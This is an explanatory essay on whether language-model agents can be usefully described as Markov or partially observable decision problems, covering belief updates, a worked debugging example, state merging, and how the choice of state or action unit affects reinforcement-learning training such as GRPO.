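# Whether language-model agents can be usefully described as sequential decision problems

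## Sequential decision problems and language-model agents

In a sequential decision problem, a decision-maker makes a series of choices, each of which affects what later ones can achieve. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) covers cases in which the decision-maker cannot see the whole situation. Both models come from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) presents POMDPs to artificial intelligence researchers. Its opening example is a robot that must use a map and poor sensors to work out which corridor of an office building it is in.

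A language-model agent is a language model that ordinary software calls in a loop. The model can call tools, such as a command shell or a web search, and receives the results as text. Papers on these agents usually state in their preliminaries that the agent's task is a POMDP. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does so for web shopping, household tasks and box-pushing puzzles, and *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues, 2026) does so for small grid-world games. Both cite Kaelbling and colleagues. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual formulation.

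It is less clear what a paper claims by describing a language-model agent as a sequential decision problem. The description might be false, or true but useless to people who build these agents or want to predict how they fail. If it fits, results about memory, delayed rewards and the value of gathering information carry over to coding agents and web agents. Otherwise, the notation makes the work look more precise than it is.

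Some papers give grounds for the second suspicion. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) declare a POMDP but omit some of its elements "for brevity". They leave out the set of states, which a POMDP assumes are hidden, and their transition function goes directly from one observation to the next. Their training method has the model write a short strategy before each action. It uses observations, outputs and a reward at the end of the attempt, but no hidden state. It still reached a 73% success rate on multi-step coding problems, against 64% for the best competing method.

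### Markov decision processes

Kaelbling and colleagues build an MDP from four parts and add a discount when they define what the agent should maximise.

- $S$ is the set of states. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment.
- $A$ is the set of actions.
- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the reward, a number, that the agent can expect at once for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
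- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. A reward loses value by this factor for each step of delay.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that $T$ and $R$ depend only on the present state and action, so knowing the earlier states would not help predict the next state or the reward. For instance, if the outcome of a software test depends only on the files now on the disk, the order in which a programmer edited them makes no difference.

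A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. The return is the total reward over one attempt, with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Kaelbling and colleagues suggest reading $\gamma$ as the probability that a run continues after each step. The discounted sum then equals the total undiscounted reward the agent can expect before the run ends. If a task has a natural end, $\gamma$ can be 1.

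The value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from there. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the expected discounted value of the next state. An optimal policy picks an action that attains this maximum in every state. Value iteration is one way to find such a policy. It starts with a value of zero for every state, computes the right-hand side of the equation, uses the results as the new values, and repeats until the values hardly change.

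### Hidden states, histories and beliefs

In an MDP the agent always knows the current state. In a POMDP it may not, so the model also includes a set of possible observations and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, which is the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

An agent that reacts only to its latest observation does badly here. The robot in the office building would do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike. It needs memory, and the fullest memory is the history, everything the agent has observed and done so far:

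$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

A policy can then depend on the history, $\pi(a \mid h_t)$. Ma et al. and Fernandes et al. both write the language model's policy this way, and some papers treat the history itself as the state.

Histories grow with every step. A belief state $b$ does not: it holds one probability $b(s)$ for each state, given the history. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

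$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o) \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by $O$ then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely and less to the others, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The update requires both $T$ and $O$. Ma and colleagues list states, actions, observations, transitions and rewards but no observation function, so the update can't be computed from their definition as it stands.

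Kaelbling and colleagues rely on a theorem here: a correctly computed belief is a sufficient summary of the history. Once the agent has it, no further detail about the past would raise its expected reward. The beliefs therefore behave like the states of an ordinary MDP, with a Bellman equation of their own:

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s) R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a,b)\, V^*(b_{a,o}) \Big]$$

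where $b_{a,o}$ is the updated belief.

An agent needs to remember more than the most probable state. A robot that is nearly certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor should probably go and read a sign, but it would have no reason to if it remembered only that the fourth was more likely. Every action can both change the world and provide information, as when a robot drives forward, crashes and learns that the corridor is a dead end. The equation accounts for both effects in one sum, so the model has no separate category for actions that gather information.

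### One pass through an agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's machine. Most of the program is the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness first assembles the context, the text the model will condition on: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of which files the agent may write to, the current working directory, and the user's request. It then sends this text to the model, which generates text in reply.

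The model's reply is either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If it is a request, the harness has to turn the text into an action. *DORA Explorer* (2026) includes this step in its formal definition. The model generates a string $y_t$, a parser $\psi$ turns it into an executable action $a_t = \psi(y_t)$, and strings that the parser cannot read count as invalid. The harness can also refuse to run a well-formed call, as *From Prompt to Harness* (2026) stresses in its account of a small coding agent.

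If the call runs, the harness appends the request and the tool's output to the context and calls the model again. In Codex, the old context is normally an exact prefix of the new one, which lets the server reuse earlier computation. A turn is one model call and the result that follows, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of outputs and observations in one attempt. (Engineers at OpenAI use "turn" for a whole exchange with the user, which may contain hundreds of tool calls.) The loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool call. The prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) also stops after a fixed maximum number of iterations.

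A model can condition on only a limited amount of text in one call, its context window, so a long run may be interrupted for compaction, which replaces part of the text with something shorter. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that checks the length of the context after each tool result and compacts it above a threshold. Codex does the same. Whether the text in the window is best thought of as an observation, a memory or a state is a separate question.

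### A bug in one of two modules

Suppose a coding agent must make a failing test pass. The bug is in module A or module B, each with probability 0.5. A diagnostic tool identifies the right module with probability 0.8, independently each time. The agent can run the diagnostic any number of times before writing a patch. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the first patch ends the attempt and that a patch to the right module always works. A real agent could rerun the test after a failed patch and then try the other module.

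The example needs a noisy tool whose runs are independent, such as a stress test that provokes the fault only sometimes. Many scripts print the same answer every time, so a second run would be worthless.

| Part of the POMDP | In the example |
|---|---|
| States | Bug in A; bug in B; attempt over |
| Actions | Run the diagnostic; patch A; patch B |
| Transitions | The diagnostic leaves the bug where it is; a patch ends the attempt |
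| Observations | The diagnostic prints "A" or "B"; the test passes or fails |
| Observation function | The diagnostic names the right module with probability 0.8 |
| Reward | 1 if the test passes after the patch, 0 if it fails; each diagnostic costs $c$ |
| Discount | None ($\gamma = 1$) |
| Initial belief | 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B |
| History | The task text, the calls so far and their results |

Each action here is one complete tool call. *Agent Lightning* (2025) uses nearly the same definition, counting everything the model writes in one call to the model as one action, though other definitions are possible.

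Say the agent runs the diagnostic once and it prints "A". The bug has not moved, so only the observation function matters:

$$b'(A) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

The first run raises the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.8, and a patch's probability of success rises with it from 0.5 to 0.8. The run is therefore worth doing if the penalty for it is less than 0.3.

With probability 0.68, the second run agrees with the first, and the belief in A rises to about 0.94. With probability 0.32, it disagrees, and the belief falls back to 0.5. If the agent has to patch straight afterwards, its average chance of success is $0.68 \times 0.94 + 0.32 \times 0.5$, which is 0.8 again. The second run therefore helps only because the agent can run the diagnostic a third time when the first two results conflict. That plan succeeds with probability 0.896 and takes 1.32 further runs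 on average, so it is worth following when each run subtracts less than about 0.07 from the reward. Solving the Bellman equation finds this plan, which an agent looking only one step ahead would miss.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through a closely related problem. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open a door or listen for the tiger, and listening gives the right answer with probability 0.85. The agent receives −1 each time it listens, 10 for opening the right door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. If it starts with no idea where the tiger is, the best long-run policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When they lower the accuracy to 0.65, the required lead rises to five.

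### The problem and the method of solving it

The tuple doesn't specify how the agent chooses. In *Beyond the Markov Property*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, Abel and Herrmann (2025) separate two tasks that the same MDP can pose. In planning, the solver knows the process completely and computes the optimal policy. In reinforcement learning, it has to find a good policy by interacting with the process. Each task has its own algorithms. Kaelbling and colleagues work on planning and assume a complete and correct model of the world.

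A language model working in an unfamiliar code repository is in neither position. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) defines a POMDP with a Bayesian belief, but acknowledges that the states, observations, transitions, observation function and discount are unknown or only partly known, and that the agent must act on each new task without training on it. This makes the textbook planning methods hard to apply. The task can still have the structure of a POMDP, just as a chess position can have a best move that neither player knows.

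Many disputes about the description confuse the two. An agent can act optimally in a POMDP without storing any probabilities. For the tiger problem, Kaelbling and colleagues turn their optimal policy into a small machine that tracks only how many more tiger noises have come from one side than the other. This refutes one common objection of this kind, that the formalism cannot apply to a language model because the model does not update probabilities by Bayes' rule.

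Another objection is that nobody can solve POMDPs of realistic size. Abel and Herrmann list some discouraging theorems. Planning over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Planning over an unlimited number of steps is undecidable, so no algorithm can handle every case. These results limit anyone who wants a guaranteed optimum for every POMDP, but they do not bear on whether a given debugging task is a POMDP, since debugging is hard however it is described.

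The same confusion also leads people to claim too much. Lin and colleagues write that agents "must maintain a Belief State" because they cannot observe the true state, and they base everything the agent does, from planning to memory, on that belief. The formalism does not support this, because anyone who knows $T$, $O$ and the starting probabilities can calculate the belief from the history, whether or not the agent stores anything like it. In the debugging example, the belief in A is 0.8 after one result even if the model ignores the diagnostic and patches B. Finding out what the model's internal layers represent takes experiments, and *Represented but Not Used* (2026) gives that representation a different symbol from the history on which the model acts.

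## Whether the description is false or empty

The main philosophical objection to describing an agent's task as a Markov decision process is that the description is either false or empty. If the states form a small fixed set, as in the debugging example, the description is false for open-ended work, where the bug might be in a third file, the test might be wrong, or the user might change the request halfway through. If the state is the agent's whole history, the description is true, but it would be equally true of any interaction, so it seems to give no information about this one.

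### A set of states that is too small

The debugging example shows how a wrong set of states can mislead an agent. Suppose the bug is in neither A nor B, and the diagnostic, which can print only "A" or "B", then prints each half the time. An agent that allows only for A and B still updates its belief as before. As in the tiger problem, its belief depends only on the lead, which is the number of readings for one module minus the number for the other. A lead of two gives a belief of about 0.94 that the bug is in the module with more readings.

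After ten coin-flip readings, one module leads by at least two with probability 0.75. The agent is then at least 94% sure that the bug is in a module that does not contain it, and it cannot detect the error from its own calculations.

Adding a state for "the bug is elsewhere" fixes this case, but the next surprise may need another. Majeed (2021) argues more generally, in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, that the real world is non-stationary (its rules change), non-ergodic (people cannot go back to their past) and non-Markovian (the latest observations are not enough to act on).

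### The whole history as the state

The other option always works. Let the state at time $t$ be the history $h_t$. After action $a_t$ and observation $o_{t+1}$, the next state is the old history with both added to the end:

$$h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad T(h_t, a_t, h_{t+1}) = \Pr(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

This process is Markov because $h_t$ already contains every earlier state, so knowing those states adds nothing. If the reward depends on the past, it is also a function of the history. The construction assumes nothing about the environment except that the probabilities exist, so it covers a coding agent, a game of chess and a conversation between strangers. It also does not determine how many decisions an attempt contains, because one can treat everything the model writes as a single choice, which turns the task into a contextual bandit.

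The drawback is that every history is longer than the one before, so none recurs within a trajectory. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014), which makes no Markov or stationarity assumption about the environment, makes the stronger claim that "no history ever repeats". Separate attempts at a task can share their first few steps, but they soon diverge when tools return long text with timestamps in it. The Bellman equation still holds, but it gives a separate value to each history. What an agent learns at one history is no use at any other unless the agent generalises by treating different histories as alike.

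### Which histories count as the same

Suppose the agent has run the diagnostic ten times, and the bug really is in A or B. Each run prints one of two letters, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible histories. Because the runs are independent and the bug does not move, only the number of "A"s matters, and it can take 11 values, from 0 to 10. For example, six "A"s and four "B"s can come in 210 orders, all of which lead to the same belief and the same best action. After twenty runs there are 1,048,576 possible histories but only 21 possible counts.

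A function $\phi$ that assigns a state to each history, $s = \phi(h)$, expresses this kind of merging. These states summarise what the agent has seen, whereas the hidden state of the POMDP is where the bug actually is. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) sets out what a good map must achieve: the current state and action alone should be enough to predict the next state and the reward. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ can therefore share a state only if, for every action $a$,

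$$\Pr(s', r \mid h, a) = \Pr(s', r \mid h', a)$$

The condition applies to the next state, not the next observation, so the map can drop a timestamp that doesn't affect anything later. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives two simple examples. In chess against an opponent whose play is fixed, the current board is a sufficient summary of the history. For repeated draws from a process with unknown probabilities, as in a clinical trial, the frequency of each outcome is sufficient. The paper also points out that a one-to-one map would defeat its purpose by keeping every feature of the history. Using the history itself as the state is one such map.

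The content of the description is therefore which histories it treats as the same, and it can be wrong about that. If the bug must be in A or B, two "A"s and no "B"s give the same belief in A as six "A"s and four "B"s, about 0.94, because the lead is two both times. If the bug could also be elsewhere, and all three possibilities are equally likely at the start, the two histories give different beliefs. After two "A"s, the belief in A is 0.69 and the belief in "elsewhere" is 0.27. After six "A"s and four "B"s, the belief in A is 0.29 and the belief in "elsewhere" is 0.69. The agent should suspect module A in the first case and look outside both modules in the second, so a description that treats all histories with the same lead as the same is now false.

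TurnTrout's blog post *MDPs are not subjective* argues that a modeller cannot choose whatever states they like, because a claim about an agent's states is a claim about how that agent encodes states and actions, and is either true or false. The post considers a game that ends when a red ghost catches the player. If this ending corresponded to an astronomical number of different states, optimal policies would tend to seek it out, because so many of the outcomes that a reward function could favour would be there. For a language-model agent, the harness partly determines the encoding. If compaction reduces two histories to identical text, the model has to treat them alike from then on, though whether it should depends on the task.

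### What merging saves

In *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?*, a March 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, the user michaelcohen argues that finite-state MDPs are not an especially powerful idea for designing strong reinforcement-learning algorithms. They let a planner store a value for each state, so when another plan leads to a state it has already valued, the planner doesn't have to work out the rest of that plan again. But michaelcohen suggests that never evaluating most plans would contribute much more to an advanced agent's success.

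The post is more cautious about planners that use function approximation, such as a neural network that estimates values or chooses actions. These planners could perform arbitrarily well, because most of their performance might come from some clever algorithm inside the network. In that case, it is unclear whether it helps to describe the network as moving among states that it classes as more or less similar. This doubt applies directly to a language model, which is a network that chooses actions. The post offers the whole interaction history as a natural alternative state. It also calls its argument small and "very disputable", and does not claim that using finite MDPs is harmful.

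A planner that looks ahead through several diagnostic readings saves a lot of computation by not evaluating the same plan twice. With up to ten readings, there are 2,047 possible histories but only 66 combinations of "A"s and "B"s, and the gap grows exponentially with the number of readings. But only a planner that enumerates possible futures gets this saving, and the loop in a program such as Codex doesn't do that.

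One commenter defended finite MDPs on two grounds. First, limits on regret (the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy) are easier to prove when the set of states is finite, and some of the proofs extend to continuous sets. Second, an algorithm could learn the map from histories to states. There may be no finite map that preserves the environment's behaviour exactly, but a learner that can work with approximate models does not need one. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) had already tried this. Its program takes random actions, searches for the map whose states best predict rewards, and then runs Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state. It repeats the search as the history grows.

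michaelcohen agreed that there had been progress on learned maps, but still thought that MDP techniques mainly avoid repeated search. The commenter replied that a learner with good prior assumptions can learn about states it has never visited. Another commenter had used MDPs to study instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to favour the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources. For that work, a more realistic model would have made the theorems much harder without adding much insight. michaelcohen also clarified that the real objection was to having finitely many states, and not to the Markov property.

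The replies make a good case for finite MDPs as a setting for proofs, but applying a theorem about them to a coding agent still requires a map from the agent's histories to the theorem's states. The post mainly considers how merging histories into states reduces the work of planning. Merging can also matter in learning, where one lesson might apply to thousands of histories.

### Markov states against histories in training

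Developers often train a pre-trained language model further with reinforcement learning, usually treating everything the model has written so far as part of the state. Other researchers have reported that this training mostly makes models more reliable at things they could already sometimes do. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, blame this limit on the choice of state and propose giving the model an explicit Markov state instead.

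The simplest example is a combination lock with ten positions and two possible actions at each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. A small neural network that received the current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps. Another network that received the list of its past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000 steps.

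Yuan and Xie also prove a performance guarantee for each approach, assuming that actions have deterministic results. For an attempt of $H$ steps, the guarantee for the agent with Markov states is

$$J(\pi^*) - \max_t J(\pi^{(t)}) \le H\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + 2H^3\varepsilon_P$$

The left-hand side is the gap in expected return between the optimal policy and the best policy that training finds. On the right, $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the error left by the optimisation, $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the error in estimating how much better or worse each action is than the policy's average, and $\varepsilon_P$ is the chance that the agent's learned model predicts the next state wrongly. An agent that uses its history doesn't need this model, so its guarantee lacks the $\varepsilon_P$ term.

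The approaches differ mainly in $C$, which is large when the policy being trained rarely visits situations that the optimal policy visits. For the agent with Markov states, a situation is a state and an action at a given step. For the other agent, it is a complete sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with $H$. Merging sequences into states lowers $C$ when many sequences lead to the same state. In Sudoku, a player can fill ten empty cells in 3,628,800 different orders and end with the same board.

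The lock doesn't illustrate this well, because an agent that acts at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making ten correct choices in a row under either description, so $C$ starts out equally large. But merging does let an agent that has been sent back to the start reuse what it learned at each position.

Both of the theorem's results are upper bounds, so the method with the weaker guarantee won't necessarily do worse. The last term also makes the guarantee trivial unless $\varepsilon_P$ is below $1/(2H^2)$, because the return can't exceed $H$. That means fewer than one wrong prediction in 200 for ten steps, and fewer than one in 20,000 for a hundred.

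For their main experiments, Yuan and Xie trained small language models on Sudoku, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and on Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between cells. The reward was 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. After each move, the new board came from the real puzzle during training and from a second language model's prediction at test time. The table gives the average success rate of Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, on new puzzles as difficult as the training puzzles.

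| Puzzle | First board and past moves | All boards and past moves | Current board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 93.5% | 91.1% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban | 2.3% | 57.4% | 76.1% |
| Futoshiki | 0.1% | 44.4% | 75.0% |

A coding agent's history includes the results of its tool calls, so the closer comparison is between all boards and the current board alone. The dramatic contrast between the outer columns is the wrong one, because a model that sees only the first board and its own moves has to work out the current board for itself. Showing the current board alone instead of all boards still helped, by 6 points on Sudoku, 19 on Sokoban and 31 on Futoshiki. The result was less uniform for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. On puzzles harder than those in training, removing the history raised its success on Sokoban from 20.4% to 66.9% but left Sudoku almost unchanged, at 56.4% against 57.1%.

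In another experiment, Yuan and Xie told Qwen3-4B during training how good each move was compared with optimal play. The model that saw only the first board and its own moves then solved 54.8% of Futoshiki puzzles, while the one that saw the current board solved 64.8%. These runs also left out the initial supervised training, so the figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table. Still, they suggest that much of the first model's difficulty was in working out which moves had earned a reward that came only at the end.

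Yuan and Xie also barred the models from reasoning in writing before each move, because models tend to predict future boards when they reason. This isolates the effect of supplying the state, but it also removes a normal way for a language model to work out the state from its history. The experiments therefore don't show how large the gap would be for an agent allowed to reason.

The puzzles have no hidden state either. For debugging, Yuan and Xie suggest using a snapshot of the code and relevant logs. In the two-module example, ten diagnostic runs leave the code unchanged, so a snapshot with only the latest log would lose nine of the ten readings. They acknowledge that, in general, shortening a history does not make the result Markov, and that existing methods of summarising an agent's context do not ensure that merged histories have the same future.

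### A world larger than the agent

Some researchers think there is a more fundamental problem than the choice of state. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) consider agents that never stop learning. They draw on Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, which holds that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. To such an agent, the world can seem to change unpredictably simply because the agent cannot represent enough of it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formally models the agent as part of the environment's state, so the environment necessarily has more capacity than any agent inside it.

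Bowling and Elelimy add that the real world never resets. Nobody can go back to the state they were in before they read a sentence, so nobody can estimate an expected return by restarting from the same point many times. They argue that moving to a POMDP does not help, because the problem is the assumptions usually made with both models, such as a finite set of states and the ability to get back to earlier ones.

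In Bowling and Elelimy's alternative, the environment gives a probability for each next observation, given the history and the agent's action, and need not satisfy any further condition. Even these critics have the agent merge histories into a finite set of states, though they do not require the states to be Markov. They also replace the search for an optimal policy with a hindsight test, which measures how much more reward the agent would have earned, from the situations it actually reached, by changing its policy in some systematic way. They concede that this test cannot rank two agents, because each reaches different situations.

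The objection applies to language-model agents more in some settings than in others. In training and on benchmarks, developers can reset the world by restoring a repository to the same version and running many attempts from the same prompt. They can't do this after a deployed agent has sent an email or deleted a customer's records. Performance guarantees are still possible for small agents, though. Abel and Herrmann cite a theorem by Dong and colleagues (2022) that limits how far a bounded agent using a form of Q-learning in a complex environment can fall short of the best unbounded agent. The limit depends on the agent's size and the environment's complexity.

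A description that merges histories imperfectly is, strictly speaking, false, but it may be accurate enough to act on. It isn't empty, because it implies that certain differences between histories don't matter much, and experiments can check that.

### Three tests of usefulness

A description of a language-model agent as a sequential decision problem can be useful in three ways, and each suggests a test.

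1. Does the description merge histories? If a paper takes the whole history as the state and never says which histories are equivalent, its notation would fit any task. In the debugging example, the description reduces 1,024 histories to 11 counts.
2. Does it guide design or training? It should affect what someone builds, such as what the harness keeps in the context or how training gives credit to individual actions. The work on Markov states passes this test for small puzzles.
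3. Does it predict failures that a plainer description would miss? Suppose someone says only that a program calls a language model repeatedly and that each call may go wrong. That is already enough to predict more failures on longer tasks. A POMDP has to predict something more specific, for example that an agent will fail more often when two situations that need different actions produce the same tool output.

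## What counts as one decision

In the debugging example, each complete tool call is one action. But the model writes each call as a series of tokens (words or parts of words), and an attempt can contain many calls. Suppose a coding agent takes 50 turns in one attempt and writes 800 tokens in each turn. The attempt contains 40,000 decisions if each token is an action, 50 if each turn is, and one if everything the model writes is a single action.

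| | Each token is an action | Each turn is an action | The whole response is one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and all text so far, including the unfinished turn | The prompt and all finished turns with their tool results | The prompt |
| Action | The next token | Everything the model writes in one call | Everything the model writes in the attempt |
| Transition | Add the token; at the end of a turn, add the tool result too | Add the turn and the tool result | The attempt ends |
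| Reward | Usually 0 until the last token | Usually 0 until the last turn, sometimes a score for each turn | The score of the attempt |
| Decisions | 40,000 | 50 | 1 |

Work on training variously treats a token, a turn, or a whole trajectory as one action. In *Agent-R1*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) treat each token as an action for a model that answers a single prompt. *Turn-PPO* (2025) uses turns. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that common practice is to treat the whole trajectory as one action, and uses turns instead. A whole-trajectory action includes the tool results, which the model did not choose.

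The three versions agree about how the model behaves, because the probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If turn $k$ consists of tokens $y_{k,1}, y_{k,2}, \dots$, then

$$\log \pi(a_k \mid s_k) = \sum_j \log \pi(y_{k,j} \mid s_k, y_{k,1}, \dots, y_{k,j-1})$$

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy gradients. The training program multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by a number that measures how good the action was, then adds up the results to update the model. If every action in an attempt gets the same number, treating the attempt as 40,000 tokens produces the same update as treating it as 50 turns. Apart from details of averaging and clipping, the choice of unit affects training only if different units get different numbers.

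### The argument that training is a bandit problem

In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a context, chooses one option (an "arm") and receives a reward, and then the episode ends. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that the usual way of training language models to reason treats the task as a bandit, even though it uses the notation of a Markov decision process. They criticize the recipe that the company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1.

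1. The state is the prompt followed by the tokens the model has written so far. Choosing a token adds it to the text with probability 1.
2. Only the finished response earns a reward, which is 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Training then spreads the credit evenly over all the tokens.
3. The problem is therefore a contextual bandit. The prompt is the context, a complete response is an arm, and writing the tokens is only a way of putting the arm together.
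4. The training algorithm therefore reduces to a form of filtered fine-tuning, in which a model generates answers, a checker sorts them, and the model learns to imitate the correct ones.

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question $q$, the model writes a group of $G$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of a response is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

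$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

GRPO gives this one number to every token in the response. Each response then gets a score,

$$J_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t} \min\big(w_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

and training maximises the average score over all questions and responses, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $w_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 in a single update.

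To get from here to fine-tuning, Samineni and colleagues drop the penalty, which other researchers had found to matter little, and assume that the ratios stay within the clipping range. Since $\hat{A}_i$ is the same for every token, it can move outside the sum, and the gradient of a response's score becomes

$$\nabla J_i = \frac{\hat{A}_i}{n_i}\sum_{t} w_{i,t}\, g_{i,t}$$

where $g_{i,t}$ is the gradient of the token's log-probability.

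With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage has only two values in each group. If two responses out of eight are correct, the advantage is 1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the other six. The update makes every token of the correct responses more probable and every token of the wrong responses less probable, as imitation would if it also trained on bad examples with a negative weight.

The second conclusion depends partly on what one calls fine-tuning. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't push down the probability of wrong answers. The version closest to GRPO does, and it also draws fresh answers from the current model and uses the same ratios and clipping. One could equally say that Samineni and colleagues turned fine-tuning into a simple form of reinforcement learning. It matters more that GRPO doesn't estimate which tokens led to the result, which is true whatever the method is called.

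Tests of the equivalence used GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The table gives the accuracy of two small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on test problems.

| Training method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9% | 37.7% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
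| Fine-tuning on correct and wrong answers | 55.7% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 65.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 51.7% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers only | 55.3% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% |

GRPO and fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect answers are within two points of each other in three of the four columns, and GRPO leads by 5.5 points in the last. With about 1,000 test problems, the choice of problems would not usually produce a gap that large by chance, though two training runs of the same method can also differ. The methods differ slightly, since GRPO gives more weight to correct answers when they are rare and fine-tuning always weights both kinds equally.

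Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, is the more informative comparison because it can give different tokens different credit. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward from any point in a response. This finer credit gave no measurable gain on the short maths problems in GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B reached 91.8% with PPO, 92.1% with GRPO and 91.5% with fine-tuning on both kinds of answer.

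Treating each token as an equal share of one decision also means that training penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less. GRPO divides by the length of the response, so an advantage of −0.58 comes to about −0.0029 per token in a wrong answer of 200 tokens but only −0.0007 in one of 800. On Countdown, the 1.5B model's wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, both under GRPO and under fine-tuning that included wrong answers. This pattern did not appear under fine-tuning on correct answers alone. Samineni and colleagues attribute much of the growth in length to the division by length, whereas DeepSeek's researchers had connected longer responses with better reasoning.

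### What tool results change

The premise about states fails once a tool result enters the context, because the model does not write the result and often can't predict it. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) treats each turn as one decision because the feedback from each turn is partly random.

In the debugging example, an agent that must choose its patch in a single decision, before it sees anything, succeeds with probability 0.5, even if that decision includes running the diagnostic first. If it can choose the patch after one reading, it succeeds with probability 0.8. A model writing a single response without tools gets no comparable benefit from choosing one token at a time, because the only new information it has after each token is what it just chose.

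One can still treat the problem as a bandit by making each arm a complete plan for what to do after every possible result. For an agent that takes ten readings and then patches, a plan must assign one of two patches to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of "A" and "B", so there are $2^{1024}$ arms. If the plan can depend only on the number of "A"s, there are $2^{11} = 2{,}048$. The bandit description is accurate, but it hides the structure that makes the problem manageable.

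Even without tools, a deterministic problem can be worth dividing into parts, as in the combination lock example. A mathematical derivation can also go wrong at one identifiable line. The bandit argument therefore also depends on its premise about credit, which rules out any learning about the parts.

Many tool-using agents are still trained with a single score for the whole attempt. *Agent Lightning* records the input, output and reward of each model call separately, but its current implementation assigns the attempt's final return to every call. *TAPO* (2026) describes the same practice in other recent work, where each step becomes a separate training sample with the advantage of the whole trajectory. An attempt of 50 turns is then recorded as 50 actions that all share one score.

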